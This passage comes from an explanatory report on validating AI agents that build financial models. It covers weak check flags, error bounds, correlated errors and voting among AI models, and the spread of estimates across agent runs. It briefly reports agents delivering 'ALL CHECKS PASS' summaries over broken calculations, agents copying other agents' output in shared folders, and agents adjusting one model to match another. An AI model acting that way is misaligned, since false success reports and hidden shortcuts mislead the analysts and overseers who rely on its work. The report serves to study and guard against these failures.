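Nearly every agent on MBABench-2.0 includes a sheet of checks with a single flag that summarises them. A green flag is useful only if an error would have turned it red, but Poeltl and colleagues found several kinds of check that would pass even if the model contained an error.

Some checks are weak because they compare a result with the numbers that produced it. For example, GPT-6 Astra tested a five-year average against the range of the same five years, as described earlier. On another task, it compared its forecast with a "same-sample benchmark", another forecast from the same inputs. Most agents' sense checks have this weakness. The main exception is in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where Fable 5.1 tests results against outside ranges, though it sometimes uses ranges derived from the financial model's own inputs instead.

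In other workbooks, the individual checks are sensible but the flag ignores some of their failures. On a task called Momentum, Grok 4.6 wrote this formula to summarise 24 rows of checks:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

The flag shows "OK" when COUNTIF finds no cells containing the word "FAIL" among the 24 checks. COUNTIF does not count a check that breaks and shows #VALUE!, so all 24 could break and the flag would still show "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found the same fault in dozens of workbooks from several agents. An easy fix is to count passes instead, so that the flag shows "OK" only when all 24 checks show a pass.

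Other flags are just text or a fixed colour. On one task, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Excel add-in delivered a summary that read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculations contained #NAME? errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave one flag a blue fill that would not change if the check failed. Excel's IFERROR function can also hide a problem at its source. If a formula replaces every error with zero, a broken loan payment calculation returns zero, and later checks receive an ordinary number instead of an error.

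A reviewer can find these faults by putting deliberate errors into a copy of the workbook. Adding $1m to one line of the balance sheet should trigger the balance check and the main flag. Typing =1/0 into a cell that feeds a check should also trigger the main flag. If the flag stays green after either change, its earlier green status is not evidence that the checks passed.

Even a check that can fail may test the wrong thing. If a reviewer repaired every flag in the faulty valuation, they would all still be green, because none tests whether the cash flow is before or after interest.

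### Testing one workbook or testing the agent

The eight tests help a reviewer decide whether to use a particular workbook, but they reveal little about the next one the agent builds. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that traditional validation assumes a method that stays the same, but an agent's method can change from run to run. To find out how reliable an agent is, a bank has to validate the process by giving the agent many tasks with known answers and counting the failures.

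Suppose an agent completes 60 representative tasks without a single failure. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the error rate *p* at which a clean run of 60 would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Even if the agent passes all 60 tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 5%, or one model in 20. At that rate, a bank that used the agent for 1,000 models a year could receive almost 50 wrong ones. One failure among the 60 tasks would raise the limit to 7.7%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 tasks without a failure.

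This calculation also depends on how the bank chooses the tasks. Running 20 tasks three times each is weaker evidence than running 60 different ones, because an agent that gets a task right once will probably get it right again. If the three runs always gave the same result, the limit would be 13.9%, as for 20 tests. The tasks must also resemble the work the agent will do. Poeltl and colleagues found that most agents get all or nearly all answers right on standard mechanics such as bond pricing, even on hard tasks, so 60 correct bond valuations would not show that an agent can value a company.

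Even the most accurate agent on MBABench-2.0 got a figure wrong in 41% of the harder tasks, so no current agent is likely to complete 60 demanding tasks without an error. For now, testing the process can help a bank decide which jobs to give an agent, but it cannot justify skipping the tests on a difficult workbook.

A count of failures also doesn't show where the agent goes wrong. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, proposes testing each stage of an agent's work separately. In his example, an agent manages a portfolio by judging what state the market is in, making forecasts based on that judgement and then choosing investments. A validator can test each stage on its own, so that a lucky result does not hide a mistaken view of the market. The same approach would trace the error in the faulty valuation to the start, where the agent misunderstood what the $8m was, rather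 than to its later arithmetic, which was sound.

A new version of the AI model, a new prompt or a new harness restarts the count, because the 60 results came from the earlier agent. If the vendor's product shows no version number, the bank may not know that it needs to restart the count.

Running the agent through the tests again is affordable, but grading its work is slow. Vals AI recorded $16 and 30 minutes per task for Fable 5.1, so at that rate 60 tasks would cost about $960 and take 30 hours to run. If professionals graded the workbooks at the same pace as the graders in FrontierFinance, they would need about 100 hours. Reusing the same 60 tasks saves the work of writing new ones, but they stop being a fair test once staff have used them to improve the prompt.

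## If several agents or methods give the same figure, is it right?

Matching figures are strong evidence only if errors in the financial models behind them are independent. Two financial models that share an input, a source or a misreading of the request can agree closely and both be wrong. AI models make many of the same errors, even when they come from different companies, so nine matching answers may be only slightly stronger evidence than two. Comparing several builds still catches many ordinary mistakes, and it takes little extra work when agents build the models.

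### Ways to produce a figure more than once

Parallel modelling means calculating a figure more than once and comparing the results. Banks and valuers did this long before agents existed, and agents have made some forms of it very easy.

| Form | What it should catch | What the builds often still share |
|---|---|---|
| A second build by another team | Slips in formulas and structure | The request, the source files and the firm's habits |
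| A challenger model, which a bank runs to test its main model | A weak or needlessly complex method | The historical data |
| A DCF beside market multiples | Assumptions far from what investors pay for similar firms | The cash flow and debt figures |
| Repeated runs of one agent | Choices that vary by chance | The AI model, the harness and the prompt |
| A vote among AI models | Errors peculiar to one AI model | The prompt, the sources and much of the training text |

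The last column matters most when the figures agree. If a second team starts from the first team's input sheet, it tests the formulas but none of the decisions that produced the inputs. A challenger model can have the same problem. Suppose a bank's main model of loan defaults uses machine learning, and its challenger is a simple regression. If both were fitted to data from ten years without a recession, both will probably predict too few defaults in the next recession.

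A vote also needs a rule for when two figures match. Multiple-choice answers either match or don't, but two sound valuations may differ by 1% because of timing. If the tolerance is too tight, good builds appear to disagree, and if it is too loose, a real error can pass as a match.

### Two methods, one wrong input

In the faulty valuation from the previous section, an agent used cash flow after interest, $8m, where it needed cash flow before interest, $10m. Suppose a careful analyst checks the result with a second method. The analyst takes next year's cash flow from the agent's workbook and multiplies it by 14, because similar listed firms sell for about 14 times their cash flow.

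| | With the wrong $8m | With the correct $10m |
|---|---|---|
| DCF, cash flow/(0.09 − 0.02) | $114.3m | $142.9m |
| Multiple, 14 × cash flow | $112.0m | $140.0m |
| Gap between the methods | 2% | 2% |
| Equity from the DCF, after $40m of debt | $74.3m | $102.9m |

The methods agree within 2% both times, yet in the wrong case the equity is 28% too low. Dividing one method by the other shows why. If *C* is the cash flow,

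DCF value/multiple value = [*C*/(0.09 − 0.02)]/(14 × *C*) = 1/(14 × 0.07) = 1.02

The comparison tests whether the discount rate and growth rate are consistent with a multiple of 14. It cannot test the cash flow, which cancels out, so an agent that misread the units and entered $10 billion would get the same 2% gap. Errors in the debt can also go undetected, because both methods subtract it. If the workbook omits a $10m lease, both equity values are $10m too high.

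Methods can share assumptions as well as inputs. Many analysts calculate a DCF's terminal value by applying a market multiple to the cash flow after the last forecast year. In the worked valuation, a multiple of 14 gives a terminal value of $72.1m in today's money and a total of $141.4m. If investors are overpaying for the whole industry and similar firms sell for 18 times cash flow, the multiple method rises from $140m to $180m, and the DCF that uses a multiple rises to $162m. The version with 2% growth stays at $142.9m, so it is the better check when the market is overpriced.

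### How much agreement is worth

Suppose *n* models each estimate the same figure, their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by *n*. With correlated errors, averaging divides the variance by a smaller number:

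Effective number of independent results = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones, and ten count as 1.8. However many models a bank adds, the equivalent number of independent models never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so the limit here is 2.

The same problem affects agreement. Take three agents that are each wrong 20% of the time, and suppose half of those errors have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous request. In 100 jobs, the shared cause makes all three wrong in 10. In the other 90, each agent makes its own mistake one time in nine. The chance that all three are wrong is

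0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

If the errors were independent, it would be only 0.2³ = 0.8%.

If the three agents' separate errors never match, they give the same figure in about 73 of the 100 jobs. In about 63 of these all three are right (90 × (8/9)³ = 63.2), and in the other 10 the shared cause leads them to the same wrong figure. The chance that an agreed figure is right is therefore 63.2/73.2, or about 86%, compared with 80% for a single agent's figure. If all their errors were independent and never matched, it would be 100%.

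Adding agents can make a unanimous figure less reliable. With ten of these agents, all ten are right in only about 28 of 100 jobs, because usually at least one makes a mistake. The shared cause still makes all ten wrong in 10 jobs, so a unanimous figure is right only 73% of the time, less often than a single agent's figure. A majority vote can still be right when a few agents make separate mistakes, and it becomes more accurate as the bank adds agents, but its accuracy cannot rise above 90%.

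These results depend on how much of the error is shared, which a user rarely knows. They also assume that separate errors never match. That assumption is reasonable for unusual slips, but two agents that both forget to subtract the debt will get the same figure.

### An experiment with 27 programmers

Software engineers faced this question decades before finance did. For critical systems such as aircraft controls, some had separate teams write the same program, then compared the versions' outputs. Systems with three or more versions could use the majority's answer. The method relied on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

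Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed, compared with about 126 tests if failures at the same rates had been independent. On two of the million tests, eight programs failed.

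About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one program and leaves shared misunderstandings. If so, the same may happen with agents, since they can see a broken formula in the spreadsheet but not a misread request.

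Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. The original conclusion covered only one fairly small program. The researchers wrote that the method could still be useful but might be less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts.

### AI models share errors too

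In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They produced 69 programs using five agent systems, 23 AI models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

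Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The task was to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The error resembles the one in the faulty valuation, where the agents also applied a familiar formula correctly, but to a slightly different question from the one asked. Changing the programming language or the agent system didn't remove the error.

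Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in existing answers from over 350 AI models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. These models are now old, but if that pattern has continued, better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

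Running the same agent again adds very little independent evidence. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 AI models approve or reject claims, solutions and programs. When one model judged the same items several times with random variation switched on, the typical correlation between its runs was close to 1, and a vote among three runs barely reduced the errors. For pairs of downloadable models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. These correlations measure the tendency behind the yes-or-no votes, so they are higher than simple correlations between errors. Repeated runs of an agent that builds a whole workbook may differ more, because it makes many more choices, but they all start with the same prompt and the same AI model's habits.

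In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula above to nine AI models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time they agreed. Some of the models' "errors" are debatable, because people often disagree on these questions and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

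The effective number of votes also depends on how it is defined. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 AI judges was worth about two votes on a measure of right and wrong answers, but between 2.3 and 6.5 on measures of how well it matched the range of human opinion.

These studies used short questions or small programs, and none measured error correlations among complete financial models. MBABench-2.0 provides a direct example from finance, where Poeltl and colleagues found that the seven agents reported a balance of share capital instead of its change. A vote among those seven would have unanimously chosen a figure about 35 times too high. Unrelated slips rarely produce the same figure because a financial model can be wrong in so many ways, but a misreading like this one does, because the wrong figure appears in the accounts, where every agent can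 find it.

### When a majority does worse than one model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority's answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote often missed it because the models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

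The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers knew which model was best only after they had marked the answers, and the panel included two models that scored below 60%. The majority vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. Voting is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, but a bank that has tested its agents would often do better with the strongest one.

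*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes a limit on voting among models. If every model gets a question wrong, no method that picks one of their answers can get it right. On a set of mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on the same 5.2%, so even perfect selection could not exceed 94.8% accuracy. The 5.2% is imprecise because it rests on just 17 problems. On science questions without answer options, which are closer to a modelling task, all the models were wrong on the same 12.7%.

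Correlations between pairs of models do not reveal this limit. Suppose three agents are each wrong on 20 of 100 jobs, and every pair of them is wrong together on 10. There are at least two ways this can happen:

- All three are wrong on the same 10 jobs, and each is also wrong on 10 others by itself. On 10 jobs, nobody has the right figure.
- Each pair is wrong together on a different 10 jobs, and no job defeats all three. Somebody always has the right figure, but two agents outvote the third on 30 jobs if their wrong figures match.

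The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. In the first, more voting cannot help with the 10 jobs, so the bank needs a better agent or better information. In the second, the right figure is always available, but the bank needs a way other than counting votes to recognise it. On the mathematics problems, Chen found that all the models failed together about 2.5 times as often as a standard estimate based on pairwise correlations predicted.

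Adding more agents also has a limited benefit. In Li and Hai's simple model, if agents are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, the majority would still be wrong about 14% of the time even in an infinitely large committee, compared with never if the agents were independent.

### Adjusting and averaging hide errors

Parallel modelling works only if people look for the reason when the figures differ. It is tempting to adjust one model until it matches the other. Suppose the DCF uses the wrong $8m, but this time the analyst calculates the multiple from the correct $10m. The results are $114.3m and $140m, and the $25.7m gap is a useful warning. An analyst who wants the methods to agree could raise the growth rate in the DCF from 2% to about 3.3%:

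8/(0.09 − 0.0329) ≈ $140m

The equity is now $100m, close to the correct $102.9m only because two errors offset each other. If the shareholders later put in money to pay off the debt, there will be no interest to deduct. The model's cash flow will then rise to $10m and its value for the firm to $175m, about $32m too high. The analyst could also have cut the multiple from 14 to 11.4, which would have made the correct method give the wrong answer.

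An agent can make either adjustment in seconds, and a request to "reconcile the two valuations" may encourage it to. A proper reconciliation explains the gap. Here, the interest deduction makes the DCF $28.6m too low. This is partly offset by a $2.9m difference in the opposite direction, which would remain even if both methods used the same input, so the net gap is $25.7m. Once the analyst has found the interest error, the growth rate doesn't need to change. Any change to one model should be justified independently of the other. If an analyst tunes one model to match another, the models' agreement is no longer evidence for either figure.

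Averaging also hides disagreement between methods. The average of $114.3m and $140m is $127.1m, which gives an equity value of $87.1m, 15% too low. A reader who sees only the average has no reason to suspect that one of the methods contains a mistake.

When every build has the same error, averaging makes the wrong figure look more precise. Suppose a bank runs an agent twelve times, the agent uses the $8m each time, and chance moves each result by about $10m either way. Averaging reduces that variation to about $2.9m (10/√12), but the average stays near $114.3m. The correct value is $28.6m higher, far outside the range the runs suggest. More generally, twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, although their random noise falls by more than two-thirds (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026).

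*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a related result about AI judges. Without outside information or further assumptions about how the judges err, no one can detect an error they all share from their scores or the differences between those scores. A bank therefore can't tell from close agreement alone whether a dozen valuations are all wrong in the same way.

### What a comparison still catches

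Errors that only one builder makes are common, and a second build is a good way to find them. In the example with three agents, a user who relies on one agent receives 20 wrong figures in 100 jobs with no warning. A user who compares all three receives 10 without warning, because the agents disagree on the other 10. The agents disagree on about 27 jobs in total, which somebody then has to investigate. Disagreement shows the user where to look, but it doesn't always mean a mistake, since analysts can reach different figures through defensible choices.

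The experiment by Ron and colleagues shows that majority voting protects well against an occasional very bad program but poorly against a misunderstanding that many programs share. They took the majority output from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The shared circle error was much harder to remove, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

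*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of tests, in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. The gain was less than half of what independent errors would have allowed, but it removed about a quarter of the failures.

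A panel of AI judges can also be more accurate than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports this result for 21 set-ups that checked product descriptions, even though they were worth only 2.6 independent votes by the usual formula. This contrasts with the Colombian law test and suggests that the mix of judges matters more than their number.

Agents have made this kind of check affordable. Two extra builds cost about $32 at the cost per task that Vals AI recorded. The larger expense is the time a person spends finding out why the figures differ.

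### How to make builds more independent

Each builder should start from the original request and source documents. In the faulty valuation, a second builder could then read the label "cash flow after interest" and choose the right line. The second builder should not see the first figure, because an agent or analyst who knows the expected answer may stop looking for errors once they reach it. For the same reason, a bank should save both results before anyone compares or adjusts them.

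If a request is ambiguous, builders can misread it in the same way even when they read it separately. One solution is for each builder to state how it understands the main terms before building. A requester who sees "cash flow after interest" in one statement and "cash flow before interest" in another can correct the request early. The requester can also catch a misreading that both statements share, which comparing the builders' figures would not reveal.

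**Using different AI models helps more than rewording the prompt.** Nogueira and colleagues found that the benefit of voting depended much more on which AI models were used than on the prompt or the programming language. When all the programs came from a single AI model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain possible if their errors had been independent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families.

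The benefit is limited, though, and accuracy can matter more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both wrong:

Both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

They found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one of their measures. For two agents that are each wrong 20% of the time, this would reduce the share of cases where both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each agent's error rate would reduce that share to 4.2%. In the researchers' own tests, mixing families had little effect on how often two models accepted the same false claim, and on one measure the rate rose slightly. A bank should therefore not add a weak agent just because a different company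 makes it.

People can also add some independence. Kohli's effective numbers for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI judges on the same questions. But the 27 programmers also shared many mistakes, so using a human builder doesn't guarantee independence.

A different method is most useful when it also uses different inputs. An analyst could check the $74.3m equity value against the price an outside investor recently paid for shares in the company, which requires no cash flow forecast. If that price implied an equity value of about $100m, the analyst would have reason to doubt the DCF. Similarly, an analyst can check a cash forecast against the bank statement.

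When builds disagree, comparing their reasons can work better than counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the step where the agents' reasoning splits and compares the evidence on each side. The system was about three percentage points more accurate than majority voting on average, though the tests used small AI models on school mathematics and general knowledge. In the valuation, the builds would split at the choice between $8m and $10m, and the label in the company's forecast would show which figure was right, even if only one of five agents had read it correctly.

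A bank can also look for shared errors when its agents agree. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a statement and its opposite in separate questions. A reviewer could ask both agents whether the $8m is cash flow before interest, and then whether it is cash flow after interest. If both agents answer yes to both questions, each has made an error, and the reviewer can see this without knowing the right answer. The test misses agents that are consistently wrong, for example if the $8m is after interest but both agents answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

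To estimate how often its agents fail together, a bank needs tasks with known answers. It could reuse the 60 test tasks from the previous section and count those on which every agent is wrong. If every agent is wrong on the same 6 tasks, the best estimate is that a vote among them can be right at most 90% of the time. With 60 tasks, the true rate of joint failure could be from about 4% to 20%, so the bank would need a much larger set to measure it well.

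## If several agents give different figures, what does the spread show?

The spread among the agents' figures reflects the choices that the request left open and any mistakes the agents made. It often understates how much a figure depends on those choices, because AI models tend to use the same few methods.

The spread can include both mistakes and defensible choices, and a reviewer has to separate them. Suppose three agents value the equity from the first section at $102.9m, $109.1m and $74.3m. The first two figures differ only in the assumed timing of cash flows during the year, and an analyst could defend either. The third comes from deducting the same debt twice, which is wrong under any method. The reviewer should discard that figure, but checking won't close the $6m gap between the other two. Somebody has to decide which timing suits the company, or report both figures.

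### How far 164 finance teams disagreed

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers drew a new sample. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) measures the spread in estimates that comes from analysts' different reasonable choices about the same data, which it calls a nonstandard error. The researchers describe this variation as "erratic as opposed to erroneous", because no single method is the right one. They measure it with the interquartile range, the width of the band that contains the middle half of the estimates.

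"Nonstandard Errors" reports a study in which 164 research teams analysed the same 720 million trade records for futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large euro-area companies. Each team estimated the yearly percentage change in six features of the market between 2002 and 2018. One was market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk, where past movements do not help to predict the next one. The median estimate for efficiency was a fall of 1.1% a year, and the interquartile range was 6.7 percentage points. The typical standard error was 2.5 points, and sampling error of that size would by itself produce an interquartile range of about 3.4 points (1.35 × 2.5). On this question, the choice of method added more uncertainty than sampling did.

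Much of the disagreement came from choices that a reader would hardly notice. Some teams compared price movements over seconds with those over minutes, while others compared days with months. How a team averaged its results also mattered. Suppose a measure alternates between 100 and 110 every day, with no trend. Its rises are 10% and its falls are 9.1%, so the average change is +0.45% a day, or about 114% over 250 trading days. A team that averages changes in logarithms gets zero. Few people would defend the 114%, so some choices are hard to distinguish from mistakes.

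The spread was smaller among papers that scored higher in peer review or were easier to reproduce. The teams revised their work after reading reviews and the five best-rated papers, which cut the spread by 47% in total. Most teams had underestimated how much they would disagree.

### 150 agents and six questions about one fund

*When AI Analysts Disagree*, by Ruijiang Gao and Steven Xiao, repeats this design with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The original took an estimated 27 years of human work, while the agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

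Each agent received every trade and every change in the best available prices for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, from 2015 to 2024. The agents worked alone, and each estimated the yearly trend in six market features. The quoted spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The realised spread is roughly what a trader who supplies those prices earns, and price impact is how far a trade moves the price.

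| Feature | Median change per year | Interquartile range, in percentage points | Most influential choice | Share of variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or levels | 88% |
| Realised spread | +4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
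| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or levels | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

The spread was widest for trading volume because some agents counted dollars and found that volume rose by 6.1% a year, while others counted shares and found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be true because the fund's price rose. If the number of shares traded falls by 4.6% while the price rises by about 11%, the dollar amount rises by 6.1% (0.954 × 1.112 ≈ 1.061). Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points.

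The median hides the split between agents that measured trading in dollars and those that counted shares. Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares, and if 16 more had done so, the median would have changed from a rise to a fall. With 90 agents at +6.1% and 60 at −4.6%, the average would be about +1.8%, which describes neither dollars nor shares. It is more useful to ask which measure the decision needs. A broker that charges a fee per share should care about the fall, while one that charges a percentage of the amount traded should care about the rise.

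Disagreement about market efficiency is harder to settle. Many agents measured it by autocorrelation, which shows how well one price movement predicts the next and is zero in a random walk. If autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, its signed value rises but its absolute value falls, as prices move closer to a random walk. The choice between signed and absolute values changed the median trend among these agents from −0.6% to +1.6% a year. But it explained only 17% of the variation across all 150 agents, so settling it would still leave most of the disagreement.

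The AI model also influenced the method. Among the Sonnet agents, 87% used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. A user who switches between the two AI models may therefore change the method without knowing it.

### Reviews barely helped, and examples led to copying

Gao and Xiao then had two AI reviewers comment on each report and let the agents revise their work. Although 42% of the agents changed their measure, the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every question. Across all six questions, agents moved away from the median more often than towards it (36% against 28%). The reviewers pointed out weaknesses but gave the agents no common reason to prefer one method.

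Next, each agent read the five reports with the highest ratings. Where agents using the same kind of measure converged, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but they seemed to be copying the reports. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top-rated reports used. On volume, 87% of those counting dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those counting shares switched to dollars. If they had found a good reason to prefer one measure, they should have moved in one direction.

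Imitation may also explain part of the fall in the human teams' spread. In the last stage, Menkveld and colleagues let teams adopt a result from one of the best papers without writing the code to produce it. Agreement reached after people or agents have seen each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right method.

Agents may also copy one another without being invited to. In trial runs where Gao and Xiao had not isolated the agents, some found other agents' output and copied it. The researchers then put each agent in its own container, a sealed computing environment. If a bank runs several agents in one shared folder, their figures could match because some agents copied others.

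### One run hides the spread, and many runs invite selection

A user who asks one agent about trading volume receives a single figure, showing either a clear rise or a clear fall. All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such a trend if there were none. The reported uncertainty covers only the method the agent chose, so the user can't tell from it that another method reverses the answer.

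Repeating the request can reveal some of the spread. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six AI models the same task, with ten attempts at each of several settings, for a total of 480. The task was to combine twelve years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada, and test whether departments that made more appointments had a higher share of reappointments. The estimated relationship varied in size and even in direction, including at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The differences came mainly from how the code prepared the data, such as how it treated missing names or decided which of two records came first.

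Most attempts still found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few could have led a user to report one. The AI models couldn't inspect the results and revise their code, as agents can, so agents might do better or worse. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with AI models from at least two providers, and considering all the results.

The wording of the request can shift the whole range of answers. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses with four AI models on three datasets, none of them financial. They kept the quantity to estimate the same and varied the prompt. They described the hypothesis as implausible in one version and plausible in another, and in the most extreme version they encouraged the agent to search for a method that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis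 was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. So an analyst who mentions expecting a high valuation may do little harm, but asking an agent to "find a way to justify $120m" could produce a very different model. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from the most extreme prompt and 21% of those from the most sceptical one. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it, because some analyses that reached the desired answer used acceptable methods.

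A user can also steer the result without changing the prompt, by running it several times and keeping the answer they like. Suppose each run has a 40% chance of reporting that trading volume fell, as it did among the 150 agents. The chance that at least one of five runs reports a fall is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

Five runs cost about $16 at the median first-stage cost that Gao and Xiao recorded, $3.17 per agent. The report chosen from those runs could be free of errors, and a reviewer who saw only that report would then find nothing wrong with it.

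This selective reporting can happen without bad intentions. An analyst who reruns the agent whenever the figure looks odd, and stops when it looks right, will also tend to keep the figure they expected. Saving every run and showing them all to the reviewer makes the selection visible. Bertran and colleagues want anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis to disclose the exact prompts and show how the result varies across methods.

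A more precise request also reduces the spread. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human research team, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. For trading volume, adding "in dollars" to the request should remove most of the disagreement.

### A narrow spread can reflect shared taste

In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same task as the 164 human teams and ran it 158 times. On most questions, the AI runs agreed more closely than the human teams did. The AI runs had an interquartile range of 4.2 points for market efficiency, against 6.7 for the human teams, and 0.1 points for the share of trading that brokers did for clients, against 1.2. The AI runs disagreed more than the human teams on one question, about the type of order clients used.

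The AI runs agreed mostly because they tended to make the same choices. They usually fitted a straight-line trend, hardly ever used daily data and rarely removed outliers, whereas the human teams' choices varied more. On several of the harder questions, the runs' typical answer also differed from the human teams'. For market efficiency, the runs' median was a fall of 0.2% a year, compared with 1.1% for the human teams. Older OpenAI models made similar choices, so rerunning the task on one of them would probably not have revealed the methods these runs left out.

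Similarly, all 150 Claude agents estimated a trend by regression, and none averaged relative changes, the method 58% of the human teams had used. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged this. They also ran 35 Codex agents on the same task, and 34 of these measured volume in shares. As a result, the interquartile range for volume was only 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 among the Claude agents. Someone who used only Codex would have seen close agreement, even though the choice of volume measure reverses the answer.

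A habit that agents share may be a good one. For example, averaging daily relative changes can produce a large trend where none exists, so agents that avoid it may be more accurate than the people who use it. Huang and colleagues use "AI error" for any systematic departure from the human results and take no position on which side is right. Readers can't tell from the figures alone whether a narrow spread comes from good judgement or from agents overlooking the same problem.

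In a valuation, every run may use the same 2% growth rate, so someone has to change the rate to find out how much the value depends on it.

### Running every defensible choice

Instead of waiting for agents to stumble on different methods, an analyst can list the defensible ones and run them all. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao divide the work among several agents:

1. One agent reproduces the original result.
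2. A second lists every choice that could affect the result, with the options for each.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid against written rules. It also fixes the test of statistical significance.
4. A fourth writes a script that runs every combination of the surviving options for the most important choices.
5. A fifth checks the script before anyone relies on the results.

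Rating the options before seeing the estimates prevents an agent or analyst from rejecting options because they give an unwelcome answer. The output is the share of combinations, or specifications, in which the original conclusion holds, and the choices that change it most.

The same approach works for a valuation. Suppose a buyer can acquire the firm's equity for $95m and wants to know whether it is worth more than that. The buyer accepts discount rates of 8%, 9% and 10%, growth of 1% or 2%, and either assumption about when cash arrives. Using cash flow after interest is not on the list, because it is a mistake. The twelve equity values, in millions of dollars, are:

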